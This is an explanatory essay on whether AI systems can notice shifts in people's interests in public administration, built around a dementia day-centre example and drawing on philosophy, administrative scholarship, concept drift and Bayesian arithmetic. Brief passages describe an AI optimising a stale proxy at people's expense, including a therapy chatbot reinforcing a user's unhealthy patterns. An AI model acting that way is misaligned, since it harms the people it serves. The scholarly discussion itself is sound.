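# Can AI systems track shifts in stakeholders' interests, and how far can judgement be delegated to them?

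## What the question asks and where it comes from

Officials, managers, trustees and carers often decide for other people. Those people's lives keep changing after they last said what they wanted, often without anyone announcing it. When AI systems take over part of this work, can they detect these changes, and how much of the deciding can a person delegate to them while remaining accountable for the result? Both questions come from public administration, the study of how government offices carry out policy, where scholars were already asking versions of them in the 1990s.

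Suppose a council runs a day centre for people with dementia, and one officer sets its opening hours, currently ten to four on weekdays. The carers, mostly spouses and daughters, bring their relatives in the morning and fetch them in the afternoon. Over one spring, the carers begin to arrive late, at half past ten or eleven, and stop coming to the monthly meeting where the centre discusses its plans. Nobody complains. The council also has a system that recommends opening hours based on daily attendance records and a yearly survey. The records show that the centre is full, and most carers ticked in the January survey that the hours suited them, so the system recommends no change.

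An officer who spent a morning at the door could learn things that neither source contains. One daughter might apologise for being late and mention that her father now needs an hour to get dressed. Another might be wearing a new employer's badge. At the meeting, the officer might notice that the people who used to argue most are missing. But the officer may work two miles away from the same spreadsheet as the system, or may see the late arrivals and conclude that the carers have become careless. The gap in the system's information also comes partly from someone's choice about what to record. Recording arrival times would have captured the lateness, though not the reason for it.

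### Interests, preferences and cues

A *stakeholder* is a person or group whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they take part in it. Stakeholders in the opening hours include the carers, the people with dementia, the staff whose shifts depend on them, and the families on the waiting list.

An *interest* is what is in fact good for a stakeholder or matters to them, even if they haven't stated or noticed it. A *preference* is what they would choose or say they want. The two often agree but can differ. Suppose the officer asks the daughter whether the centre should change its hours. She might say no because she fears that the council will end up cutting a day if it reopens the question, or because she has not admitted to herself how tired she is. In either case her preference is the same as in January, but her interest now lies in a later finish, or perhaps in an hour of help at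 home each morning, which is not a matter of opening hours. A preference can also change without a matching change in interest. For example, a carer may start asking for Saturday opening because a neighbouring town has it, but gain little if she gets it.

A *shift* is a change in a stakeholder's interests or preferences since they were last stated or recorded. A *cue* is anything observable that suggests a shift without stating it, such as a life event, a silence or a change of tone. Late arrivals and empty chairs are cues. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity used in place of an interest the system cannot observe. A full attendance record is a poor proxy here, because the carers will keep bringing their relatives as long as they can.

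This distinction makes the question harder to settle by measurement. Even a recent survey that people answer honestly measures their preferences, not their interests. A test that compares an AI system's guesses with what people later say they want also measures preferences, so a system could score well without having identified anyone's interests. The officer has no direct access to interests either, but needs to be right about what is good for the daughter when overruling her for her own good.

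### Noticing, updating and weighing

Tracking a shift in a stakeholder's interests takes three steps: *noticing* the cue, *updating* the belief about the stakeholder, and *weighing* the updated belief in the decision. It helps to find out which step failed before blaming the officer or the machine, because a remedy for one step does little for the others.

If the records hold only a daily headcount, information about late arrivals never reaches the system, and a cleverer model would make no difference. The system, like an officer who never visits, would need other inputs, such as arrival times, notes from the staff at the door, or a phone call to the people who stopped coming. Sometimes the cue does arrive, but detail is lost when it is recorded. *Soul of a new machine*, an article on self-learning algorithms in public administration, points out that such systems must convert gradients into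 discrete values before they can process them, and that they force ambiguous data into an existing category or create a new one for it. If a form offers only "present" and "absent", and a carer arrives with a relative at eleven, close to tears, the form records only that the relative is present. The article reasons from how the techniques work and reports no measurements, and its description fits tables of coded data best. A system that received the staff's written notes would at least have a record of the carer's distress.

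Updating fails when a cue arrives but the belief doesn't change. The officer notices the lateness but puts it down to carelessness. The system has the arrival times, but lateness in its past data always meant snow or roadworks, so it treats the spring lateness as noise and keeps relying on the January survey. More data of the same kind will not help much. The officer needs a better explanation of the lateness and the system needs retraining, or the council could let survey answers expire after a few months. *Soul of a new machine* also argues that such systems must unlearn to produce accurate output, but that unlearning is much harder for them than learning. If that is right, updating is the most worrying step when interests change, because every shift leaves some old information to discard.

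Weighing fails when the decision-maker has correct beliefs about stakeholders' interests but decides as before. The officer knows that the carers are worn out, but the staff contracts end at four and the yearly appraisal measures cost per place. The system may estimate the carers' strain accurately but have a target that rewards only filled places. Someone then has to change the target, the contracts or the officer's authority. *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023), a philosophical paper, argues that AI systems in public administration often act as indifferent bureaucrats, and that they can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform. Among twenty officers, a few will go out of their way for a tired carer, whereas a single system used in twenty day centres would treat tired carers the same way in all of them.

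Even a decision-maker who gets all of this right may face a conflict. A later start suits the daughter, but her father may do better with the routine he knows.

### Discretion, delegation and accountability

No regulation sets when the day centre must open, so the officer has *discretion*, the authority to choose among several permitted decisions by judging the case where no rule settles it. The idea has a long history in law and public administration. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, trace it to Davis, who in 1969 described an officer's freedom "to choose among possible courses of action and inaction", and to Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* of 1980. Lipsky wrote about public employees who deal with citizens face to face, such as welfare workers and police officers, and argued that their daily choices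 in effect become the policy. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, finds the concept multi-faceted, and its use varies between fields. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports that scholars of human-computer interaction tend to treat discretion as a design problem of building people's tacit knowledge and values into a tool, while scholars of public administration mean the latitude itself and the value-laden choices that come with it. A designer could therefore build the officer's knowledge of the carers into the day centre's system and still leave the officer nothing to decide.

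*Delegation* means letting another person or a system make all or part of a decision while keeping formal authority over it. It comes in degrees. The officer might ask the system for a summary of the records, ask it for a recommendation, or let its recommendation take effect unless someone objects. An *override* is a decision by the officer that departs from the system's recommendation. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that the algorithm itself is not a site of discretion. He sees the threat in how automation changes the relationships between the existing actors, where it can reduce discretion and human commitment. On this view, an officer who adopts the recommended hours every year without reviewing them has given up some discretion without the system gaining any.

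*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences. Goldsmith and Yang attribute its usual tension with discretion to standardisation: the more officials fit decisions to the case, the less uniform the decisions become, and the harder it is for an auditor to judge them by one standard. Suppose the officer moves the day centre's opening to eleven because the carers looked exhausted. A councillor who asks why will find only a full attendance record and a survey showing satisfaction in the file. The cues that are hardest to record are the hardest to cite afterwards, so a demand for documented reasons can also push an officer towards the same evidence that the system uses.

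### From the front desk to the system designer

*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, published by Barth and Arnold in 1999, is an early treatment of AI in this setting. It discusses responsiveness, judgement and accountability in turn, and those headings still divide the problem well. An office cannot respond to a shift in interests that it fails to notice or update on. Judgement is needed most where interests conflict and someone must weigh them, and accountability concerns who answers for the outcome. In their review of the field, Goldsmith and Yang count Barth and Arnold among the scholars who thought computers might curtail discretion by automating tasks and reducing the need for human judgement.

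*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how decisions about student grants in the Netherlands passed from officials to computers over several decades. In the early period, officials knew most of their students because the group stayed much the same from year to year. They sometimes phoned a student to ask how things were going, or asked the dean about the student's progress. Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. In practice they pressed a button to accept it, although they were still formally responsible. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decisions, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

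Bovens and Zouridis call the end point of this development a system-level bureaucracy, in which discretion moves to the system designers, legal specialists and IT experts who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to link. In one case, the administrative court rejected their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses, which they had built into the software. At the day centre, whoever decided that the attendance record should hold a headcount but no arrival times also determined what the system could detect, probably without considering carers.

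The same officials awarded a girl less than a boy on the ground that she could sew her own clothes, so the old arrangement was less attractive than the phone calls make it sound. A head of department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. He noticed a cue, revised his view of the student and let that affect his decision, but he may well have been wrong, since he didn't know whose car it was. Bovens and Zouridis write that the expert system "will not look out the window to check whether you have come by car". They see this as a protection against arbitrary power, and cite research in comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. They also warn that rigid systems can be arbitrary too, when facts that matter to one person's case get lost in the conversion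 to digital form.

In a system-level bureaucracy, an official steps in only after the citizen gives some signal, such as a complaint or a notice of objection. This is a weakness for people who do not complain, such as the carers at the day centre, because nothing brings their cases back to a human being. Several of the remedies that Bovens and Zouridis propose also depend on the citizen speaking up. A hardship clause helps only people who draw attention to their special circumstances, and a charter that promises an individual assessment on request helps only people who request one. Customer panels come closer, but they require going to meetings, which the carers have stopped doing.

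It is uncertain how far the Dutch story applies to a decision like the officer's. Bovens and Zouridis wrote about "decision-making factories" that apply a legal framework to thousands of individual cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They also observed that laws with an if/then structure convert easily into algorithms, while laws that only list the interests an official must weigh do not. Setting a day centre's hours requires this kind of weighing.

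Later writers dispute the direction of AI's effect on discretion. In *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024), Goldsmith and Yang call Bovens and Zouridis's worry "understandable but imprecise" and expect AI to take over routine tasks and leave officials more time for cases that need judgement, though their argument is largely a forecast. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared health insurance auditing with policing and concluded that AI's effect on discretion does not simply rise or fall as an organisation moves from the street level towards the system level. They add that AI may speed up that move even in organisations that had resisted it.

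### The argument in three claims

The case against handing such decisions to machines is still current. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, a preprint on the replacement of civil servants since COVID-19, argues that algorithmic tools govern through statistical regularities, and that they can mishandle atypical cases and obscure who is responsible. In everyday form the argument about interests runs as follows:

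1. People perceive subtle shifts in stakeholders' interests.
2. AI systems do not.
3. Therefore people should not delegate judgement about those interests to AI systems.

The claim about people usually goes unexamined. An attentive officer at the door could notice the carers' exhaustion, but this does not show that officers are usually at the door or that they interpret what they see correctly. The Dutch grant officials provide an example for each side. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point to well-documented sources of error and bias in human cognition and group decision-making, to which public administration is prone. Philosophical accounts of how administrations track public interests, such as Frost's, are relevant to the claim, but so are counts of how often people get it right.

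Whether AI systems fail to perceive shifts depends on the system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) calls it imprecise for research to treat black-box machine learning and hand-coded rules as the same governance problem. The grant computer of 1986 followed coded rules and could not have registered a change that nobody had foreseen. Current systems can learn from data and update their internal models without instruction at each step, as Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* notes. One of the commentary's examples is a machine-learning system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that combines administrative records into risk scores for child-welfare screening. A system with that kind of access might pick up the father's two hospital stays, which no carer mentioned at the door. A system may also miss a shift because it never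 received the relevant cue, rather than because it cannot use it. If an officer who has met the carers is compared with a system that has only a headcount, the result depends as much on the information the system was given as on its ability to use it.

The two claims before the conclusion are not enough to establish it. Even if people notice shifts and systems do not, the officer could notice them, pass them on, and let the system work out which hours fit the staff rota. If systems notice shifts better than officers do, there could still be good reason to keep the decision with the officer, because the carers are owed an explanation from someone who can face consequences for it. Theories of responsibility differ on whether a person can give that explanation for a machine's judgement. The Dutch official who pressed the button in the early 1980s was formally responsible for every grant.

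## Philosophical arguments that reading interests takes human judgement

People who say that AI systems cannot perceive subtle shifts in interests usually offer this as an intuition. Philosophers have given reasons that could support it, though many of them were writing about law or virtue and did not discuss machines. Applying their reasons to AI requires a further premise about what machines can do, which tends to be the least defended part of the argument.

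### Cases that no rule covers

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that every law is general, but that on some matters no general statement can be correct. The legislator writes down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. Aristotle attributes this difficulty to the nature of human action, not to a fault in the law or the legislator. When an exception arises, he says, we should decide as the legislator would have done if present. He compares such a decision to the lead ruler that some Greek masons used, which bends to fit each stone.

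Suppose the council has a rule that a day centre changes its hours when a third of the carers ask for it in the January survey. The rule works in most years, but it fails this spring because the exhausted carers have asked for nothing. A sensible officer would set the rule aside.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, develops Aristotle's remark into an account of how a good person thinks. A kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which McDowell calls "a sort of perceptual capacity". He holds that nobody can codify what such a person knows. With two further lines about machines, the argument runs:

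1. A kind person reliably judges what each situation requires.
2. If this judgement consisted in applying rules, someone could in principle write a code that always gave the answers a kind person accepts.
3. Whatever code anyone writes, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes its own author as wrong.
4. So the judgement does not consist in applying rules.
5. Machines can only apply rules.
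6. So machines cannot make this judgement.

McDowell defends the steps up to the conclusion about rules but doesn't discuss computers. He replaces rules with the perception of *salience*, which is seeing one fact about a situation as the one that calls for action. For example, someone leaves a pleasant party because a friend is in trouble and open to being comforted. The party was a reason to stay, but for a person who sees the situation rightly, the friend's trouble silences that reason rather than outweighing it. McDowell adds that kindness takes more than responding to feelings, since sometimes the fact that matters is that somebody else has a right. On this account, an officer who overlooks the father's need for routine out of sympathy for the tired carers has not been fully kind.

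Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a consideration that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. A carer's lateness might be a reason to offer her help, but if she is late because she is finally sleeping through the night, it might be a reason to leave things alone. If Dancy is right, a list of relevant factors marked "for" and "against" would mislead.

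The premise that every code eventually fails looks sound, at least for decisions about what to do, although philosophers dispute it. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that some considerations, such as having made a promise, always carry some weight, although no formula fixes how much. Following Ross, the council could write down that a carer's exhaustion always counts in favour of help. But it could not specify in advance how exhaustion ranks against the father's routine in every case, which is enough for McDowell's argument.

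The uncodifiability argument gives much less reason to think that detecting a shift takes human judgement. Whether the daughter has become exhausted is a question of fact, and a crude rule could answer it fairly well. "Phone anyone who arrives late three times and misses a meeting" would probably catch many of the exhausted carers. The rule would not determine how much their exhaustion should matter, so uncodifiability is mainly a difficulty for weighing interests, and less of one for noticing shifts or updating on them.

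### Whether a learner can go on as people do

The premise that machines can only apply rules is true of the Dutch grant computer but not of systems that learn from examples, at least if "rules" means principles that somebody could state. Rogan's *Know-how*, an essay on big data and tacit knowledge, describes an algorithm that learns to tell melanoma from freckles by trial and error on images, without anyone having to write down what distinguishes the two.

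The code that McDowell rules out is a set of universal principles from which a person could deduce what to do. A defender could reply that a trained network is a computer program and therefore a code, but this changes the meaning of the word, because millions of numerical weights are not principles of that kind. McDowell allows that science might explain a person's steady behaviour by a physiological mechanism, but he rejects the idea that consistent judgement must rest on a formula. If any mechanism counted as a code, human brains would be as much of a problem for his thesis as computers.

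Wood and Rebera (2026) defend practical judgement in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, writing mainly about military AI and drawing on McDowell. They hold that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot. They argue that these capacities cannot be codified, since otherwise developers could, and probably would, have coded them into the systems. This argument, too, assumes that the systems lack the capacities, which is the point in dispute. It also fits badly with their own description of machine learning, in which a system determines part of its program from data without a person necessarily overseeing the process.

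Wood and Rebera's better argument is that nobody could train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on the decision to shoot. The system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sun, details that make some soldiers hesitate. That is surely right, but nobody trains a soldier on every factor either. The question is why a person can generalise from a few examples to a case unlike any of them, and whether a machine can do the same.

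McDowell offers an account of how people learn to handle new cases. A pupil sees what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and then handles new instances without further advice. McDowell thinks it doesn't help to suppose that the pupil has guessed a hidden formula. He says the teaching works "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life". He takes the phrase "forms of life" from Wittgenstein by way of the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who meant by it shared interests and feelings, a shared sense of humour, and agreement on what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Without that background, a pupil could follow every example so far and then continue differently from everyone else. Wittgenstein imagined someone who learns to add two, continues correctly as far as 1000, and then writes 1004 and 1008.

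The argument against machines needs the premise that a learner that does not share human nature and human ways of living will not apply what it learns to new cases as people do. McDowell doesn't assert this. He says that the shared background makes the pupil's learning possible, but not that nothing else could. A language model has never been tired or had an ageing father, but it has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who have. Much of what Cavell lists, including what people take as a rebuke, shows in how they write. Philosophy alone cannot establish whether learning from this writing is enough for a model to handle new cases as people do.

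The melanoma example is weaker support for using AI to read interests than it seems. A doctor can diagnose a mole, so the algorithm has correct answers to learn from, whereas a system trained on what carers later asked for would learn their preferences rather than their interests.

### Attention and care

Some philosophers think the difficulty of reading interests lies with the observer. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch imagines a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law undignified and tiresomely young, although she always behaves well towards her. Later she suspects that she has been snobbish and jealous, looks again, and sees the younger woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. The daughter-in-law has not changed, and the older woman may have received no new evidence. Murdoch considers this second look a moral achievement that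 takes just and loving attention.

Lawrence Blum applied a similar idea to the workplace in *Moral Perception and Particularity*. One of his examples is an administrator whose employee has a painful leg condition. She knows about the condition and accepts that the organisation has to accommodate it, but she keeps offering less than he needs because she doesn't fully appreciate what the pain means for him.

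Neither Murdoch's example nor Blum's is about machines. Turned against them, the argument would be:

1. To see what matters to someone, an observer must attend to them justly.
2. Only an observer who cares can attend in this way.
3. Machines do not care about anything.
4. So machines cannot see what matters to someone.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith did the most to support the claim that machines do not care. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he separates *reckoning*, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from *judgement*. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he defined judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and accountable to the situation where it is used. By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, which he thought was compatible with caring about the world.

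In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after Smith's death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes the steps by which he connected care with thought. To take something as an object in the world, a system must be able to tell appearance from reality, and it must care about the difference, so that being wrong matters to the system and not only to its users. It must also take itself to be a knower. Smith thought that the computers of his day failed these conditions because nothing mattered to them. Mitchell agrees and thinks the same is true of current language models, which produce text about their beliefs and desires but, in her view, have no self for which anything is at stake.

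If she is right, whether machines can still detect a shift depends on what it means to "see" what matters. In a thin sense, a system sees the daughter's exhaustion if its output changes reliably when she becomes exhausted, much as a thermometer registers a fever. In a richer sense, seeing her exhaustion includes grasping it as a reason to help. McDowell builds the richer sense into his notion of salience, which he says can be understood only in terms of seeing something as a reason for action. On his definition, a system without a will perceives no saliences, but it does not follow that its recommendations will be wrong.

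The argument shows that machines miss shifts only if caring is necessary for detecting them. Caring certainly helps people do so. An officer who cares about the carers keeps looking when nobody has asked for a report, and phones those who have stopped getting in touch. Wood and Rebera similarly say that people can be halted by something that matters even when they were not looking for it. A system directed to look for tired carers might find them without caring, because its designers already cared enough to have it look. It is less clear whether a system built to forecast attendance would notice a change nobody foresaw, such as a carer beginning to bring her father in the same unwashed shirt.

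Smith used the term *registration* for the way people make the world intelligible by conceptualising and categorising it. He regarded this as an achievement of intelligence that AI researchers had taken for granted. Mitchell remarks that language models receive the world "on a silver platter" in the form of human text. If staff at the day centre write "new badge, late again, looked worn out", they have done most of the noticing before the system reads the note. A system that draws the right conclusion from the note has shown that it can update on a cue, but not that it could have noticed the badge itself during a busy morning.

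These arguments don't show that people usually read interests well. In Murdoch's example, jealousy leads someone to misjudge another person for years, and McDowell cites her in warning that "selfish fantasy distorts our vision". The officer who would have to renegotiate the staff contracts has a motive to see the carers as careless rather than exhausted. An AI system has no such vanity, although the people who choose its target and data may pass on their own. Smith too described judgement as a standard to which human thinking should aspire. A fair comparison would therefore measure an actual machine against an actual officer, tired at the end of a long week, as well as against that ideal.

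Wood and Rebera take that officer seriously. They treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and overload deplete and rest restores, and they argue that experienced people use less of it on the same decision. By default they would not use opaque systems, but they would let a commander hand over some tasks if carrying on alone would exhaust the judgement needed for the rest. This is awkward because the commander must use the judgement that is running out to assess how much of it is left. They answer that this assessment takes honesty and courage, and that superiors should keep such systems away from commanders who lack those qualities.

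A stronger case for care, which does not depend on detection, is that the daughter may value having somebody notice how she is doing and care about it. Accurate monitoring does not satisfy that interest if no person acts on it. A phone call from the officer might satisfy it, even if a system suggested whom to call.

### Officials as a community

Aristotle and Murdoch mostly have one judge or observer in mind. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that tracking interests is the work of a group, and she aims the argument at machine learning from the outset. Her *publicness* is a quality of administrative decisions that officials reach in ways that let them follow the public's varied view of its interests. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

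1. The public has no single, settled view of its interests that officials could look up.
2. Officials therefore have to decide by prudence, guided by rules whose meaning depends on changing circumstances.
3. Prudence requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice and experience.
4. By arguing with one another and with elected representatives, officials build up this knowledge, take in conflicting signals from the public and keep any one person's view from settling the matter.
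5. Machine-learning models produce explicit knowledge from data, without dialogue, criticism or social experience.
6. So decisions that rely on these models are less able to follow the public's view of its interests.

The premise about the public comes from the legal theorist Martin Loughlin, who describes politics as a conflict between rival visions of how to live, with no agreed standard for choosing among them. *Tacit knowledge* is Michael Polanyi's term for know-how that people cannot fully state as rules, like an artist's skill. Frost places it in what Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger called *communities of practice*, groups whose members learn by taking part. The exchanges with elected representatives include hearings, budget reviews and reports in which officials alert legislators to new problems.

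Frost calls the operation of machine learning "almost antithetical" to such a community. One of her examples is a system that the Dutch authorities introduced in 2013 to find fraudulent applications for childcare benefits. The authorities immediately suspended payments to applicants with high risk scores, and officials then reviewed the cases without learning why the model had flagged them. Critics attacked the system mainly for discriminating by nationality. Frost also objects that nobody had debated the scores, even though people can dispute which applicants deserve suspicion. She makes the same objection to the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, where proxies in the data replace the public's contested views on what counts as neglect.

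Frost's premise about tacit knowledge has the same problem as the claim that machines only follow rules. If tacit knowledge is skill that nobody can articulate, Rogan's melanoma detector has some. Frost means something richer, a familiarity with colleagues, institutions and unwritten standards that comes from working among them. But then she needs to show that this familiarity is necessary for following the public's view, and not just how people happen to do it. She cites empirical studies in which agencies do work as communities of experts. These studies are evidence that the dialogue takes place, but they don't show how accurately the officials track what the public thinks.

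Frost grants that bias and private interests can capture an administration. She claims only that human administrations have a potential that models undermine. At the day centre even that potential looks limited, because dialogue among officials and councillors will not bring in carers who have stopped talking to either. Frost's officials also follow the public's *view* of its interests, which is closer to a preference than to an interest, so they could meet her standard and still miss what the carers need.

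Her premise that models work without dialogue fits the predictive systems she discusses, which turn records into a score or a category, but it doesn't obviously fit a system that converses. An officer could ask a language model why it recommends keeping the hours, object that the survey is old, and get a revised recommendation along with a question about who has stopped coming. Colleagues could read the exchange and disagree with it. If the problem with the risk scores was a lack of dialogue and criticism, a conversational system can provide some of both.

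Such a system may still fall short of taking part in the practice. The reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its recommendation, and Wood and Rebera count large language models among the systems whose workings nobody can follow, even in principle. A colleague usually remembers an argument they lost months ago, but a system can draw on it only if somebody has saved it or used it for retraining. Frost also counts a sense of duty and personal investment in the situation among the marks of administrative expertise, and she and Smith agree on this point. Frost argues too that a model can determine a decision even when people have the last word, because its output shapes everything that follows. This worry also applies to a system that drafts the options for a meeting, perhaps more strongly, since fluent reasons are easier to accept than a bare score.

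### What experiments could refute

Combined with the premise about learning, the argument from uncodifiability implies that trained systems should do well on cases like those in their training but go wrong on new ones, as Wittgenstein's pupil does. Researchers could test this by writing new cases with unfamiliar cues and comparing a system's readings with those of competent people. The comparison has to allow for disagreement among those people, because McDowell expects hard cases in which one person says "you simply aren't seeing it" and the other remains unmoved. If the system diverged from people no more than they diverge from one another, that would be strong evidence against the premise about learning. Existing tests of how well language models judge what people want are directly relevant to this premise.

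An experiment could also test the claim that care is necessary for unprompted noticing. The experimenter could give officers and systems a routine task, such as forecasting attendance, include the unwashed shirt somewhere in the file, and record who mentions it. Wood and Rebera's account of judgement as a resource predicts that officers will mention it less often late in a long shift, and that this decline will be smaller among experienced officers.

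Frost presents her main claim as conceptual, but her theory yields at least two predictions. Offices where officials argue over cases should follow public opinion more closely than offices where each official works alone, and introducing a model should narrow the difference. She also expects officials who review unexplained outputs to lose their skill over time, which an agency could check by having them decide a sample of cases unaided each year.

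Other parts of these arguments do not depend on how well AI systems perform. If a system detected every shift in every carer's life, Murdoch could still hold that it had given nobody loving attention, and Smith that it was only reckoning. Frost writes that giving effect to the public's interests is "by definition" something only a public can do, and that rule by a model's account of those interests is domination in itself, whatever its consequences. These are claims about what people owe one another and who may decide in their name. They give a reason to keep the officer in charge of the opening hours, but by themselves they do not show that the officer is likely to notice the tired carers before the system does.

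## Formal models of deciding for people whose interests change

Whether the officer or the system notices the tired carers depends partly on what evidence they receive and how strong it is. Simple mathematics shows where a decision-maker, human or machine, goes wrong when interests change.

### When past cases stop predicting

Let X be the contents of a carer's file and Y be whether the ten-to-four hours suit her. A model fitted to past cases estimates P(Y | X), the chance that the hours suit a carer with a given file. An experienced officer does something similar informally. *Concept drift* is a change over time in how X and Y occur together. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) divides it into *real drift*, a change in P(Y | X), and *virtual drift*, a change in P(X), the mix of cases.

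Suppose the hours used to suit 90% of carers with full attendance, but suit only 50% this spring. In this example of real drift, a model that predicts "suits" for every carer with full attendance goes from being wrong about 10% of them to being wrong about half. If more carers have taken jobs, but what carers with jobs want and what carers without jobs want have both stayed the same, the drift is virtual, and a model that takes employment into account can stay accurate. It may still fail on cases unlike any in its data, such as the first carer who works nights. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls a spread into new kinds of cases "expansionary virtual drift".

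Real drift is hard to detect when the files look the same as before. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) describes this case, in which P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. Monitoring the attendance records would not reveal it. Monitoring outcomes alone would not be enough either. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), an engineering paper, points out that a change in Y can come from either kind of drift. The council would need fresh pairs of files and outcomes, which it could get by phoning ten carers a month.

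Splitting past data at random into training and test cases is a common way to test models, but *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) reports the argument that it may conceal drift. If both sets contain spring cases, the model has already learned from the change it is being tested on. Training it on cases up to December and testing it on the spring would be more informative. Regular changes, such as a dip in attendance every August, are easier to handle because a model can learn them, and *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not count them as drift.

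Once real drift has happened, old data misleads the model. Suppose the council has 400 old cases, in which the hours suited 90% of carers, and 40 new ones, in which they suited 50%. Pooling them gives 380 out of 440, or 86%, so the model would keep recommending the same hours. Dropping the old cases gives the right answer here, but the estimate then rests on only 40 carers and has a standard error of about eight percentage points. A decision-maker who discards old cases too quickly therefore risks mistaking chance variation for a shift. An officer who relies on twenty years of experience faces the same trade-off.

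### A proxy that stays fixed

Retraining on fresh data can correct for drift if the data record the right outcome. It cannot correct a proxy that no longer follows the interest. Suppose the system scores opening hours by places filled, and that a filled place has some average benefit to the carer, in invented units:

| | Places filled | Benefit per place, January | Total, January | Benefit per place, spring | Total, spring |
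|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten to four | 40 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.7 | 28 |
| Eleven to five | 36 | 0.9 | 32.4 | 0.9 | 32.4 |

In January both the proxy, which is the headcount, and the carers' interest favour the existing hours. By spring the later hours are better for the carers, but the headcount still favours the existing ones by 40 to 36. Counting again would not correct the mistake, because an accurate count would give the same result. A more powerful system would do more harm if it found other ways to fill places at the carers' expense. Proxies have done comparable harm in public programmes.

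Something similar can happen when the proxy is a person's own earlier judgement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences once and then train it to satisfy them. If the user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them even though he would later have questioned them.

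### What one cue proves

A decision-maker who receives a cue must still judge how far to trust it. Suppose that 17.5% of life events change what a person wants, the rate that Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) estimated in *HorizonBench* from people's ratings of their own preferences. Suppose also that late arrival follows 80% of the events that bring a change and 20% of those that don't (both rates are invented).

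A change and a late arrival both follow an event in 0.175 × 0.8 = 0.14 of cases. A late arrival follows without a change in 0.825 × 0.2 = 0.165. Late arrivals therefore follow 0.305 of events, and by Bayes' rule the chance of a change after one is 0.14 / 0.305, or about 46%. The cue has raised the chance from 17.5%, but the old record is still the better guess, at 54%.

The officer can keep to the old record, act as if the carer's wishes have changed, or ask her. Suppose either mistake carries a loss of 1. Keeping to the record then has an expected loss of 0.46, and acting on the shift has one of 0.54. If the carer's answer is certain to be right, asking is the best option whenever the loss from asking is less than 0.46. For a carer who arrives on time, the chance of a shift is only 0.035 / 0.695, or 5%, so a phone call that carries a loss of 0.1 is worth making to late carers but not to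 those who arrive on time.

Changing one number at a time can reverse the choice:

| Change to the example | Chance of a shift after the cue | Better choice without asking | Asking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | Keep to the old record | 0.46 |
| Lateness follows 10% of events without a change | 63% | Act on the shift | 0.37 |
| 21.9% of events bring a change | 53% | Act on the shift | 0.47 |
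| Missing a shift costs 2 | 46% | Act on the shift | 0.54 |

The answer changes if the false-alarm rate falls below about 17%, which the officer might achieve by ignoring lateness on snowy days, or if the share of events that bring a change rises above 20%. The 20% threshold is inside the 95% confidence interval that Li and colleagues give for their estimate (13.2% to 21.9%), so the true share could be high enough to change the answer. When the loss from missing a shift is 2, the officer's belief is the same as in the original example, but the decision differs. The officer and the system could therefore agree on how likely a shift is and still recommend different hours, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

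Two assumptions make the example easier than real cases. The first is that anyone who acts on a shift knows what the carer now wants. If there is a 63% chance that her wishes have shifted, and three new wishes are equally likely, each has a 21% chance and the old wish is still the most likely at 37%. The second is that she answers correctly when asked. If she does so only 80% of the time, because she fears that the council will cut a day, asking is worth 0.26 rather than 0.46.

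If the form has no field for arrival times, the record looks the same whether or not a carer's life has changed. The two cue rates are then equal and cancel out of the formula, so the chance of a shift stays at 17.5% for any officer or model using only the form. Suppose instead that staff note only half of the late arrivals, at random. A noted late arrival still means a 46% chance of a shift, but the chance when none is noted rises from 5% to 12%. A system that takes an empty field to mean that no late arrival occurred will therefore underestimate the chance of a shift.

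### Systems that can change what people want

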